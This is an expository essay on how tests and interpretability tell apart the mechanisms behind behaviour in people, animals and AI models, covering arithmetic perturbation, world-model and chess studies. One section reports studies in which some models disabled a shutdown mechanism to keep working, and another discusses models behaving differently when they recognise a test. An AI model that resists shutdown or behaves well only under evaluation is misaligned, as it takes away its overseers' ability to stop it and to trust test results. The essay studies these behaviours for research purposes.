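| rare screen, win | repeat | switch |
| rare screen, no win | switch | repeat |

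Daw and colleagues found signs of both patterns. People were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, as a model-free learner would, but the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition was usual or rare, as it would for a planner. Individuals differed considerably, and only 10 of the 17 showed the planner's pattern. The researchers also fitted a mixture of the two mechanisms to each person's choices, and the median weight was 61% for the model-free part and 39% for the planning part.

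### Passing the task without planning

The logic of the two-step task holds as long as the table includes all the competing strategies. Akam and colleagues simulated several that it leaves out, mainly because researchers wanted to use the task with animals.

An animal has little reason to plan in the original task. In the simulations, the model-free learner won on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%, while choosing at random won on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports no advantage from planning in simulations of this task. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version in which the usual transition happens 80% of the time and there is no second choice. One screen gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these rates swap every 50 trials. In this version, the planner wins on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

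After this improvement, the model-free learner showed the planner's pattern in the analysis, even though it ignores transitions. This happened because of what it had learned before the trial. Suppose it chooses A while blue is the better screen, which is a mistake. The chance of landing on blue and winning is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If red is the better screen and A is correct, that chance is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A win on the rare screen therefore means the choice was probably a mistake, and the learner tends to make mistakes when it has no strong preference between the symbols. It is then less likely to repeat its choice, whatever happens on the trial. Adding a term for whether the previous choice was correct removed the false sign of planning.

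A different rival survives that correction. It treats the place where it last won or lost as a cue and, through ordinary model-free learning, acquires four rules:

- after a win on red, choose A
- after a win on blue, choose B
- after no win on red, choose B
- after no win on blue, choose A

Someone who chooses A, lands on blue and wins will switch to B under the second rule, just as a planner would. But these rules amount to a lookup table with four entries. They stay the same even when the better screen changes, and they involve no prediction of where a symbol will lead. A tester can still distinguish this system from a planner by checking the effect of earlier trials, because the system's choice depends only on the last trial, while a planner's also depends on earlier ones, with older trials counting for less.

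The habit-based system that is hardest to tell from a planner also uses earlier trials. It tracks the probability that blue, rather than red, is currently the better screen. If that probability starts at 50%, one win on blue raises it to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. A second win raises it to about 94%, ignoring the small chance that the screens have just swapped. The system then follows a fixed habit, choosing B if blue is probably better and A if red is. It wins about as often as the planner, and its choices look much the same even when the analysis goes back several trials.

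Akam and colleagues could still distinguish the two by fitting both models to the choices and comparing the fits. But they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials for each system, while a person usually completes about 200 trials. People may also follow none of the models exactly, or mix several.

Akam and colleagues did not think that this overturned most of the findings on people. Participants were usually told in advance how the symbols and screens were connected, and a few hundred trials leave little time to develop a habit that produces the planner's pattern. The concern is greater for animals, which train for much longer, and perhaps for people with a lot of practice. A demanding second task normally disrupts the planner's pattern in people, but after extra training it no longer does. Akam and colleagues suggest that these people may have replaced planning with a habit based on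 which screen is better. If so, they would still pass the test without planning, unlike the overtrained rats, which failed the devaluation test.

This matters for research that uses the pattern to measure planning. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, for instance, uses it to measure model-based behaviour in people with alcohol use disorder. A participant who only kept track of where the money was could score high without looking ahead.

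One remedy is to change which symbol usually leads to which screen. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task with such reversals. After a reversal, a win on blue no longer means B is the right choice, so the four rules fail, as does the habit of choosing B whenever blue seems better. A planner can adjust by learning the new connections.

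The study presents the reversals as preventing such strategies, which is right for the two that Akam and colleagues simulated. A more elaborate habit could still succeed, but it would have to estimate which screen is better and which symbol leads there, then store the right choice for each of the four combinations. Akam and colleagues had already noted that reversals make this kind of strategy much more complex, but they did not say that reversals make it impossible. As with the goose and the horse, the new test rules out the alternatives its designers had in mind, but not others that would produce the same choices. The elaborate habit is also more like planning than the simpler strategies are, because it must keep track of where each symbol leads. Akam and colleagues think model-based and model-free control may be better understood as a spectrum than as two separate kinds, and they suggest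 recording brain activity where behaviour can't settle which strategy a subject is using.

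## What can tests from outside show about language models?

Tests from outside can show that a language model does more than repeat stored answers, and can expose faults that people would miss in ordinary use. So far they have seldom shown which mechanism produces the answers. As with the goose and the horse, testers look for a situation in which the candidate mechanisms would produce different behaviour. Language models are convenient to test because a tester can start every comparison with a fresh conversation.

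### Changing the numbers or the wording

Suppose a model correctly answers 17 to the question "The clinic gave 12 vaccinations in the morning and 5 more in the afternoon. How many did it give that day?" It may have recalled the answer to a very similar question in its training data. It may have used a heuristic such as "if the question contains the word 'more', add the numbers". Or it may have worked out how many vaccinations the clinic gave in each half of the day and added them. Testers can tell these explanations apart by altering the question.

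| Alteration | Recall | Heuristic | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 replaces 12 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| "12 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon" | 17, if the match is close enough | no rule applies | 17 |
| "12 in the morning, 5 more than in the afternoon" | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| "12 in the morning and more in the afternoon" | 17 | 12 | no answer is possible |

A tester can detect recall by changing a number in the question, but this can't distinguish a heuristic from calculation. To do that, the tester has to remove the clue the heuristic relies on, or keep the clue and change what the question means.

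Mirzadeh and colleagues applied this idea on a large scale in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which replaced a fixed set of school maths problems with many controlled variants. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues studied three versions of the DeepSeek-R1 model, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. When prevented from doing so, they still solved about a fifth of a set of school problems at the first attempt in languages such as English and Chinese. The models might have worked out the answers internally or met the problems in training, so Liu and colleagues changed the numbers and reworded the problems to investigate which.

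For each model and language, Liu and colleagues took the problems the model had solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. They changed one number in each problem so that the old answer would be wrong. Separately, they reworded the problems without changing the numbers or the meaning. The largest model gave these results in three of the eleven languages.

| Test | Written reasoning | English | Japanese | Swahili |
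|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number changed: model gives the old answer | no | 32% | 47% | 37% |
| Number changed: model gives the old answer | yes | 20% | 26% | 22% |
| Reworded: model gives the right answer | no | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Reworded: model gives the right answer | yes | 99% | 98% | 92% |

If the model had only recalled its answers, it should have kept giving the old answer nearly every time the numbers in a problem were changed. It did so for about a third of the English problems. That figure overstates recall, because about one in ten of the edited problems had the same answer as before. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models partly memorise but largely recompute their solutions.

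The number test does not fully support the second half of that conclusion. Liu and colleagues counted how often the old answer came back, not how often the new answer was right, and a model that used a heuristic or guessed would also have stopped giving the old answer. A program that returned the answer to the most similar stored problem might have passed the rewording test. But if it matched problems loosely enough to do that, it should also have returned the old answer after a single number changed. Together, the two tests are therefore good evidence that recall does not explain most of these answers, but they do not distinguish heuristics from calculation.

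Liu and colleagues also let the models write out their reasoning, cut it off partway, and asked for an answer. On the school problems, the models often gave the right answer before it had appeared in the text, but they rarely did so on problems from a mathematics competition. The models' ability to answer early does not extend far beyond easy problems. A heuristic would have this limit, but so would a calculation that can handle only a few steps at once.

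Rewording has revealed similar weaknesses in tests of language. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) tested whether models can tell which expressions refer to the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" do in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school". Recent models did well on the standard tests but often failed after slight changes to the context that Porada would not expect to trouble a person. This suggests that at least some of the successes depended on clues in the original wording.

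### Hiding part of the input

A model that works out its answer from the information in a question should do worse when some of that information is missing. In *TempoBench*, Holzer, Fishell and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models two tasks based on written descriptions of finite-state machines. In the simulation task, the model received a series of inputs and had to give each output and the next state. In the cause task, it received a completed run and had to name the smallest set of inputs that a particular output depended on.

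One of their machines is a bot that handles proposed changes to software. If the tests pass and a reviewer approves, the bot moves a change into review. After that, it prints "hold" whatever happens next. If the tests then fail and nobody approves, the bot prints "hold", but neither fact affected the output.

DeepSeek R1 got 96% of the steps right when simulating the machines. On the cause task, it got only 32% right among the steps where some input had mattered. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83% and 33%. These figures are lower limits because answers that the scoring program could not read counted as wrong. When models that did not write long reasoning made mistakes on the cause task, they nearly always named too many inputs, often by copying the whole condition attached to a rule.

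The scores also show how well a fixed script can do on a badly balanced test. One small model answered "no input mattered" at every step of the cause task. Because that answer was usually correct, the model scored 78% over all the steps, ahead of DeepSeek R1's 70%, even though it scored zero on the steps where an input had mattered.

Holzer and colleagues then removed some of the machine's rules from the description. DeepSeek V3.2, writing out its reasoning, produced the following scores.

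| Rules shown | Simulation | Causes, steps where an input mattered | Causes, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 24% | 72% |
| 50% | 42% | 22% | 43% |
| 25% | 29% | 25% | 46% |

Simulation became much worse, as expected if the model had been reading the rules. But the score for causes barely changed on the steps where an input mattered, and Holzer and colleagues infer that the model had never used the rules to reason about causes. In some of the runs they examined, models whose rule was missing wrongly treated another rule's condition as satisfied. The clinic's similarity program made a comparable mistake when it told a cat owner to leave the cat behind the building.

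The scores for all steps fit this explanation less well. They fell from 72% to 43% when half the rules disappeared, so the model seems to have used the rules to recognise steps where no input mattered. The 24% was also already so low that it had little room to fall. The test gives good evidence that the model depended on the rules for simulation, but only mixed evidence that it ignored them when looking for causes.

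Holzer and colleagues say the models that write long reasoning find causes by "brute force", because they simulate what would have happened with different inputs. That seems harsh, since trying the alternatives is a sound way to find out which inputs mattered, and the program that produced the correct answers for TempoBench does the same.

The missing-rules test covered only DeepSeek V3.2 and a small model that Holzer and colleagues had trained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not tested, so one cannot tell from its low score on the cause task whether it would also carry on as before without the rules.

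### Two routes to the same corner

A model's answers can each look right and still contradict each other. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, demonstrated this with taxi journeys in Manhattan. They turned each journey into a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, east, east", and trained models to predict the next direction. They never gave the models the real map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

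The models did very well on the usual measures. Almost every direction they chose was possible at that point, and a model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

Checking only whether the next step is legal is a weak test, however. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random always makes a legal move until one of the columns fills up. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

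Vafa and colleagues' stronger test compares two routes that end at the same place. Suppose one taxi has gone north and then east, another has gone east and then north, and both are now at the same corner with the same destination. Both can take the same routes from there because, in the terms of finite-state machines, their histories lead to the same state. The researchers gave a model both partial routes and compared the continuations it allowed, meaning those in which it gave every step a probability above 1%. A model with a consistent map would score 1.

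They also tested the models with detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's direction with another legal one, and the model had to find a route from there.

| Routes used in training | Same-place score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of a detour at each step | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| shortest routes after random changes to street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
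| random routes | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues drew street maps from the models' directions to show what the directions implied. Their drawing program kept to Manhattan's real streets for as long as the directions allowed. The maps still contained streets that could not exist, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed bridges over the streets below. A few slips in the directions could not explain this, because when Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the models' errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

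The usual explanation of this experiment, that the impossible map made the model fail when it met a detour, fits the models trained on shortest routes but not the model trained on random routes. That model also implied an impossible map, yet it coped with detours at half of its steps. It was almost perfect at a companion test, which checks that different places lead to different continuations, and this ability may be enough to recover from most detours. An inconsistent map is therefore a sign that some tasks may go wrong, but it does not show which ones.

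Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of test on language models with puzzles about three people in three seats. The descriptions "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" leave the same single arrangement. A system that keeps track of the seats should therefore accept the same further statements after either one. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on this test. GPT-4 is an old model, so its score is weak evidence about current ones. The method still applies to any task in which a tester knows which histories lead to the same state.

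### Giving a model a new task

Even a model that answers consistently may have learned only what its training task required. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a model on one task and then teaching it a related one from a few examples. How the model handles other cases of the new task depends partly on what it had already learned.

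They trained a model on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun, and it predicted later positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment, they searched for the formula that best described its predictions in five different samples of solar systems. They found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19*m*₁, which does not even include the distance. When a comparison model received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search found Newton's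 law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relied on heuristics for particular tasks rather than one general law. The result is strong evidence that the model did not apply Newton's law to the new task, but weaker evidence about how it had predicted the orbits. Kepler predicted planetary positions very accurately without a law of force, so a model could also predict orbits well without one. The further training may also have failed to use something the model had already learned.

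A second experiment suggests what such models learn instead. The researchers took a model trained on moves in the board game Othello and further trained it to reconstruct the board. It often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Its original training had rewarded it for predicting moves, and two boards with the same legal moves call for the same prediction about what is legal next.

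To teach a model a new task, the tester must be able to train it, which goes beyond black-box access but does not require reading the model's activations or weights.

### Rewording the instructions in a shutdown test

The tests so far had right answers. Finding out why a model behaved as it did is harder. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. The paper reported that when a message warned models during a task that their machine would be shut down, some of them disabled the shutdown mechanism and continued working.

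A model might disable a shutdown mechanism to preserve itself, or only because it was instructed to complete a task and a shutdown would stop it from finishing. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in Palisade's original situation.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an attempt to separate the two explanations in its title. The researchers read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in Palisade's shutdown test and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the model stopped resisting.

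Palisade had also tried stronger wording. In one version of the prompt, it asked the model to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished. In another, it used capital letters to say that the model must do so, and in a third it added that this instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not reliably stop it in OpenAI's reasoning models.

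Replying to Google DeepMind, Palisade agreed that something like a drive to complete the task explained much of the behaviour, and that a general motive to survive did not. It still considered the original demonstration useful, but accepted that nobody yet understood the models' motives well enough. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Palisade's fuller paper, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, which differed greatly in how often they resisted. Resistance also depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. Models were less likely to obey that instruction in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, and neither a simple motive to survive nor a simple conflict between instructions explains it.

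The rewording also did not rule out another explanation. In the discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one commenter suggested that a model might recognise that avoiding shutdown is useful for many goals, but not treat this as a strong enough reason to override an explicit instruction. Such a model would resist when the instructions were vague and comply when they were clear, as Gemini did. Another commenter replied that following instructions and removing an obstacle to the current task were enough to explain the results.

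Both commenters' explanations fit the same results, so a tester would need different situations to choose between them. The instructions about shutdown remain vague in the two situations on the right of this table.

| Explanation | Shutdown clearly takes priority | The task is already finished | The shutdown affects only another program that the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tries to finish the task | complies | complies | resists |
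| It has a weak tendency to preserve itself | complies | resists | complies |
| It has a strong tendency to preserve itself | resists | resists | complies |

Google DeepMind's prompt matches the first situation, and its result is evidence against a strong tendency in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testing the other two situations would help distinguish the remaining explanations. A model could also have both tendencies and might then resist in both of those situations.

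In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) called for this kind of comparison, with clear hypotheses and control conditions. They compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers had relied too much on anecdotes and been too ready to see human traits in the animals. In a well-known anecdote from those years, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for it, or she may have noticed some water and then a bird. A single episode can't settle which, just as a single transcript in which a model avoids being shut down can't settle why it did so. Researchers made progress on the shutdown dispute by changing the instructions and comparing the results.

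### Tests that appear in the training data

All of these methods assume that the tester knows roughly what is new to the model. But developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where researchers also publish their test questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which training data can spoil a test. The data may contain the test questions or close copies, so that a model can answer from memory. Or it may contain many other questions of the same type. A model may have to reason its way through a problem if it has seen only three like it, but after seeing 10,000 it may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern.

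Suppose a model that calculates gets 90% of a set of questions right, and a model that only recalls gets 10% right if the questions are new. A correct answer to a new question then multiplies the odds that the model calculates by 9. If the questions and answers were in the training data, the model that recalls may also get 90% right, in which case a correct answer leaves the odds unchanged.

Altering the numbers helps if the original questions have leaked, at least until the altered versions are published and leak too. TempoBench avoids this by generating new machines on demand. But new examples do not help if a model has practised that type of problem a lot. When Holzer and colleagues trained a small model on TempoBench together with general instructions, its simulation score rose from 0% to 65%. It had not seen the machines in the final test, so it could not have recalled their answers.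 Even so, its score does not mean the same thing as an equal score from a model that had never been trained on such tasks.

Nwadike and colleagues do not count completing familiar patterns as reasoning. That may be too strict, because practice can also teach a reliable method, as it does when a pupil learns long addition. To tell whether a model has learned a method or a set of shortcuts, a tester again has to see how it behaves on problems unlike those it practised on. An outside tester often can't identify such problems, because developers seldom publish their training data in full.

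### Tests that a model can recognise

A model may also behave differently because something in the text indicates a test. Similarly, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. The measurements were accurate, but they did not show how much the cars polluted on the road.

For a language model, the relationship can be written as

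reply = *f*(request, signs of a test).

If every test contains such signs, the tester learns only how *f* behaves when they are present. More tests of the same kind do not help, and the rule of three gives no limit on failures in ordinary use, because the tests do not resemble that use. A model can behave differently in tests without anyone having deliberately programmed it to, since training may reward one kind of reply to questions that look like exam questions and another kind in ordinary conversation.

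Signs of a test can also confuse a comparison between prompts. Ordinary users seldom warn a model that its machine may be shut down, and almost never add in capital letters that it must allow this. Palisade's strongest wording therefore made the instruction clearer and the situation more like a test of obedience. Either change could explain a drop in resistance. To separate them, a tester could give shutdown the same clear priority in the plain language of a workplace manual.

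A tester can also remove suspected signs one at a time, or build test conversations from records of real use. Even if the replies stay the same, the model may be responding to a sign the tester has not noticed, as Clever Hans did.

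## What has looking inside neural networks shown that their behaviour did not?

Looking inside neural networks has shown that two networks can give the same answers by different methods, that one network can use several methods for a single answer, and that a model can describe its own method wrongly. This work needs white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's weights and internal values, so most of it concerns small networks, openly published models, or companies' studies of their own models.

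A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of activations into the next. Researchers can read these activations with a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact about the input from the activations alone. They can also make an internal intervention by switching activations off, replacing them with activations from another input or adding a pattern to them, and observing how the output changes. A probe can show that information is present, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses it. The clinic's booking program, for example, might store every patient's age and never use it.

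### Two ways to add on a clock face

In modular addition, the count starts again after a fixed number, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. Two of these networks learned to add and arranged the numbers internally in circles, as on a clock face, but used the circles differently.

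One network used a method called the Clock, which other researchers had already described. On an ordinary clock face each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. Together they make 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. The network stores each position as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, so it has to add the angles with the formulas

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

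sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*.

This means multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's. The network can do this through attention, the part that moves information between positions in the input.

The other network's attention was fixed, so it could not multiply in this way. It used a method that Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one straight line through the centre of the clock. For example, 6 + 7, 11 + 2 and 10 + 3 all lead to 1, and their midpoints lie on a line at 15°. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The areas around the lines look like slices of pizza, with two opposite slices for each answer.

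The Pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. This weakness appears in the scores that the network gives to the possible answers before it picks the highest. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the score for answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* is

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
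- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

On a 12-hour clock, the right answer gets these scores:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some pairs come close. The Pizza network makes up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair far apart on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of its circles, it got only 33% of sums right. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91% right and the Clock network got all of them right. They also compared the Pizza network's scores with both formulas, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

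The final answers alone would not have shown which network used which method. A tester who could also see the scores could have found the difference from outside, because in the Pizza network the score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. But the difference would have been hard to interpret without knowing about the two methods.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with designs between these two. Small changes in design could switch a network abruptly from one method to the other, and many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of one more general method. In both, each group of neurons responds most strongly to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the right answer is where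 the sets overlap. So whether the two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is.

### How language models add

The clock-face networks only did addition, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied addition in a general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's activations with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9 or a mention of Texas. They traced how features influenced one another for a particular input, then checked the result by suppressing or adding those features in the original model.

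Asked for 36 + 59, the model correctly answers 95. Two paths lead to this answer:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. It adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a total near 92.
- The other path works out the last digit. It combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and gets a total ending in 5.

Of all the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but they found no sign of it inside the model. They also traced the features in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same two paths, so the model had not switched methods. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations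 in its training data, but learns to add through a different process.

Even a wrong answer might not have revealed the method. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A model whose rough estimate was 88 instead of 92 would also get 85, because that is the closest number to 88 that ends in 5.

The second path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, which the model also uses outside arithmetic questions. For instance, the feature for 6 + 9 was active when the model was about to complete the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A stored table can therefore be one part of a method that works in many situations, as it is when a pupil does long addition.

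In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already found something similar in four openly available models, including versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights. To find which components mattered, they gave a model a question such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activations with those from a different question, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the later layers of the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers.

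Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important neurons to a rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions where the rule applied, and by less on other questions. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because several other rules also supported each answer. In Pythia, another of the models, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen from the rules that applied to a question, brought accuracy close to zero.

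Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The evidence against memorised answers is good. The contrast with an algorithm is less sharp than the phrase suggests, because rules that are each too weak to give an answer can determine one together. Suppose one rule limits the result of 226 − 68 to numbers from 150 to 180, and another requires a final 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 remain, and a second, narrower range could leave only 158. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths combine in much the same way.

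The bag of heuristics fails on some questions. On those questions, the neurons with relevant rules gave slightly less total support to the right answer than on questions the model got right, although on average there were more of these neurons. Nikankin and colleagues had first suspected that too few rules applied. They caution that they could only find the kinds of rules they had thought to look for. The models they studied also treat a number such as 226 as a single unit, and a model that reads each digit separately might learn the schoolbook method more easily.

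### A rhyme chosen before its line

Language models write piece by piece. When one produces a rhyming couplet, the finished poem doesn't show whether the model chose the rhyme in advance or wrote the second line freely and picked a suitable rhyme only at the end.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose the last word only when it reached the end of the line.

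When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote different words in the middle of the line, ones that led up to "habit". When they also added a feature for "green" from another poem, the model became likely to end the line with "green". These changes worked only when made at the line break. The researchers also added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the matching word 70% of the time.

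Changing the features at the line break changed the words the model wrote before the rhyme, which is good evidence that those features helped determine the whole line. It does not show that the model always plans its poems, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes improvise. They also say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and the examples they published are ones where it succeeded.

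### Looking ahead in chess

By 2024, neural networks could play strong chess by processing the position once per move, without a separate program to try out sequences of moves. Such a network might consider future moves internally, or it might have learned a very large number of patterns that usually indicate a good move.

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for the difference inside the network of the chess program Leela. They used tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without considering what happens after the first move. Replacing the activations for a single square had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move when a later move would land on that square. Switching off one attention link that carried information about a future move also made the network much less likely to choose the right first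 move.

These interventions suggest that the network uses information about future moves in such positions. They do not show the exact algorithm, or how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games, because the researchers chose positions that reward looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues also tested only a single line of play, not whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers more than one possible sequence of moves. It also found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that its look-ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

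A network can also look ahead and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses by Jenner and colleagues on puzzles where the network fails to play the solution. It argues that the network still looks ahead in these puzzles, but that general preferences learned in training override the look-ahead. A tester who saw only the moves would take these failures as evidence that the network cannot look ahead.

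### From reading a board to changing it

In the board game Othello, players place black and white discs on a grid and turn over the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?* describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on written lists of moves until it could predict likely next moves. The model never saw a board, but the researchers trained a probe on its activations and could read off where the discs were. Its predictions alone did not show this, because they might have come from common sequences of moves.

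A successful probe does not prove that the model has a map of the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on AI systems that act as well as talk, gives two reasons. First, a powerful enough probe may learn to do the task itself. For example, Othello-GPT's activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might work out the board from that list. Second, the model might not use the information that a probe can read.

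Researchers dealt with both problems by editing the model's internal board. Suppose a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square, and Black may play on the empty square only because this would trap the white disc. If the researchers change the white disc to black in the model's activations, the move no longer traps anything. A model that uses its internal board to predict moves should then stop treating the move as legal, whereas a model that relies only on the list of moves should still treat it as legal, because the list has not changed. Editing the internal board did change Othello-GPT's predictions.

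This is much stronger evidence than the probe, but a model can use a map of the board and still rely on heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues cite a later study which found that a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game did so with many separate heuristics. Vafa and colleagues' Othello model produced wrong boards, but that does not contradict Li's result either, because a model can use information about the board for its original task without applying it well to a new one.

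### Recall and calculation in one answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might be repeating an answer from a very similar sentence in its training data, or it might work out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both inside the model. One path went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while a shortcut linked Dallas directly to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The two-step path was therefore strong enough to determine the answer despite the shortcut.

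Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, made it easier to separate recall from calculation by teaching small language models some wrong answers. One model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had a random wrong answer. For instance, it might be shown 3012 + 2473 = 7143, when the correct sum is 5485. Every digit of the wrong answer differed from the correct one, so the model could produce it only by memorising it. By the end of training, the model reproduced almost all the wrong answers and also added new numbers correctly.

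From outside, the model might seem to skip the calculation when it recognises a memorised sum. To check, Du and colleagues read the activations after each layer as if they were the model's final output, looking at the first digit of the answer to sums for which the model had memorised a wrong answer.

| Point in the model | Reads as the correct first digit | Reads as the memorised first digit |
|---|---|---|
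| one layer before the end | about 50% | about 10% |
| final layer | about 0% | about 100% |

The model had often computed the correct digit and then replaced it with the memorised one. During training, it had also learned to give the correct answers to these sums before the wrong ones, although the correct answers were not in its training data.

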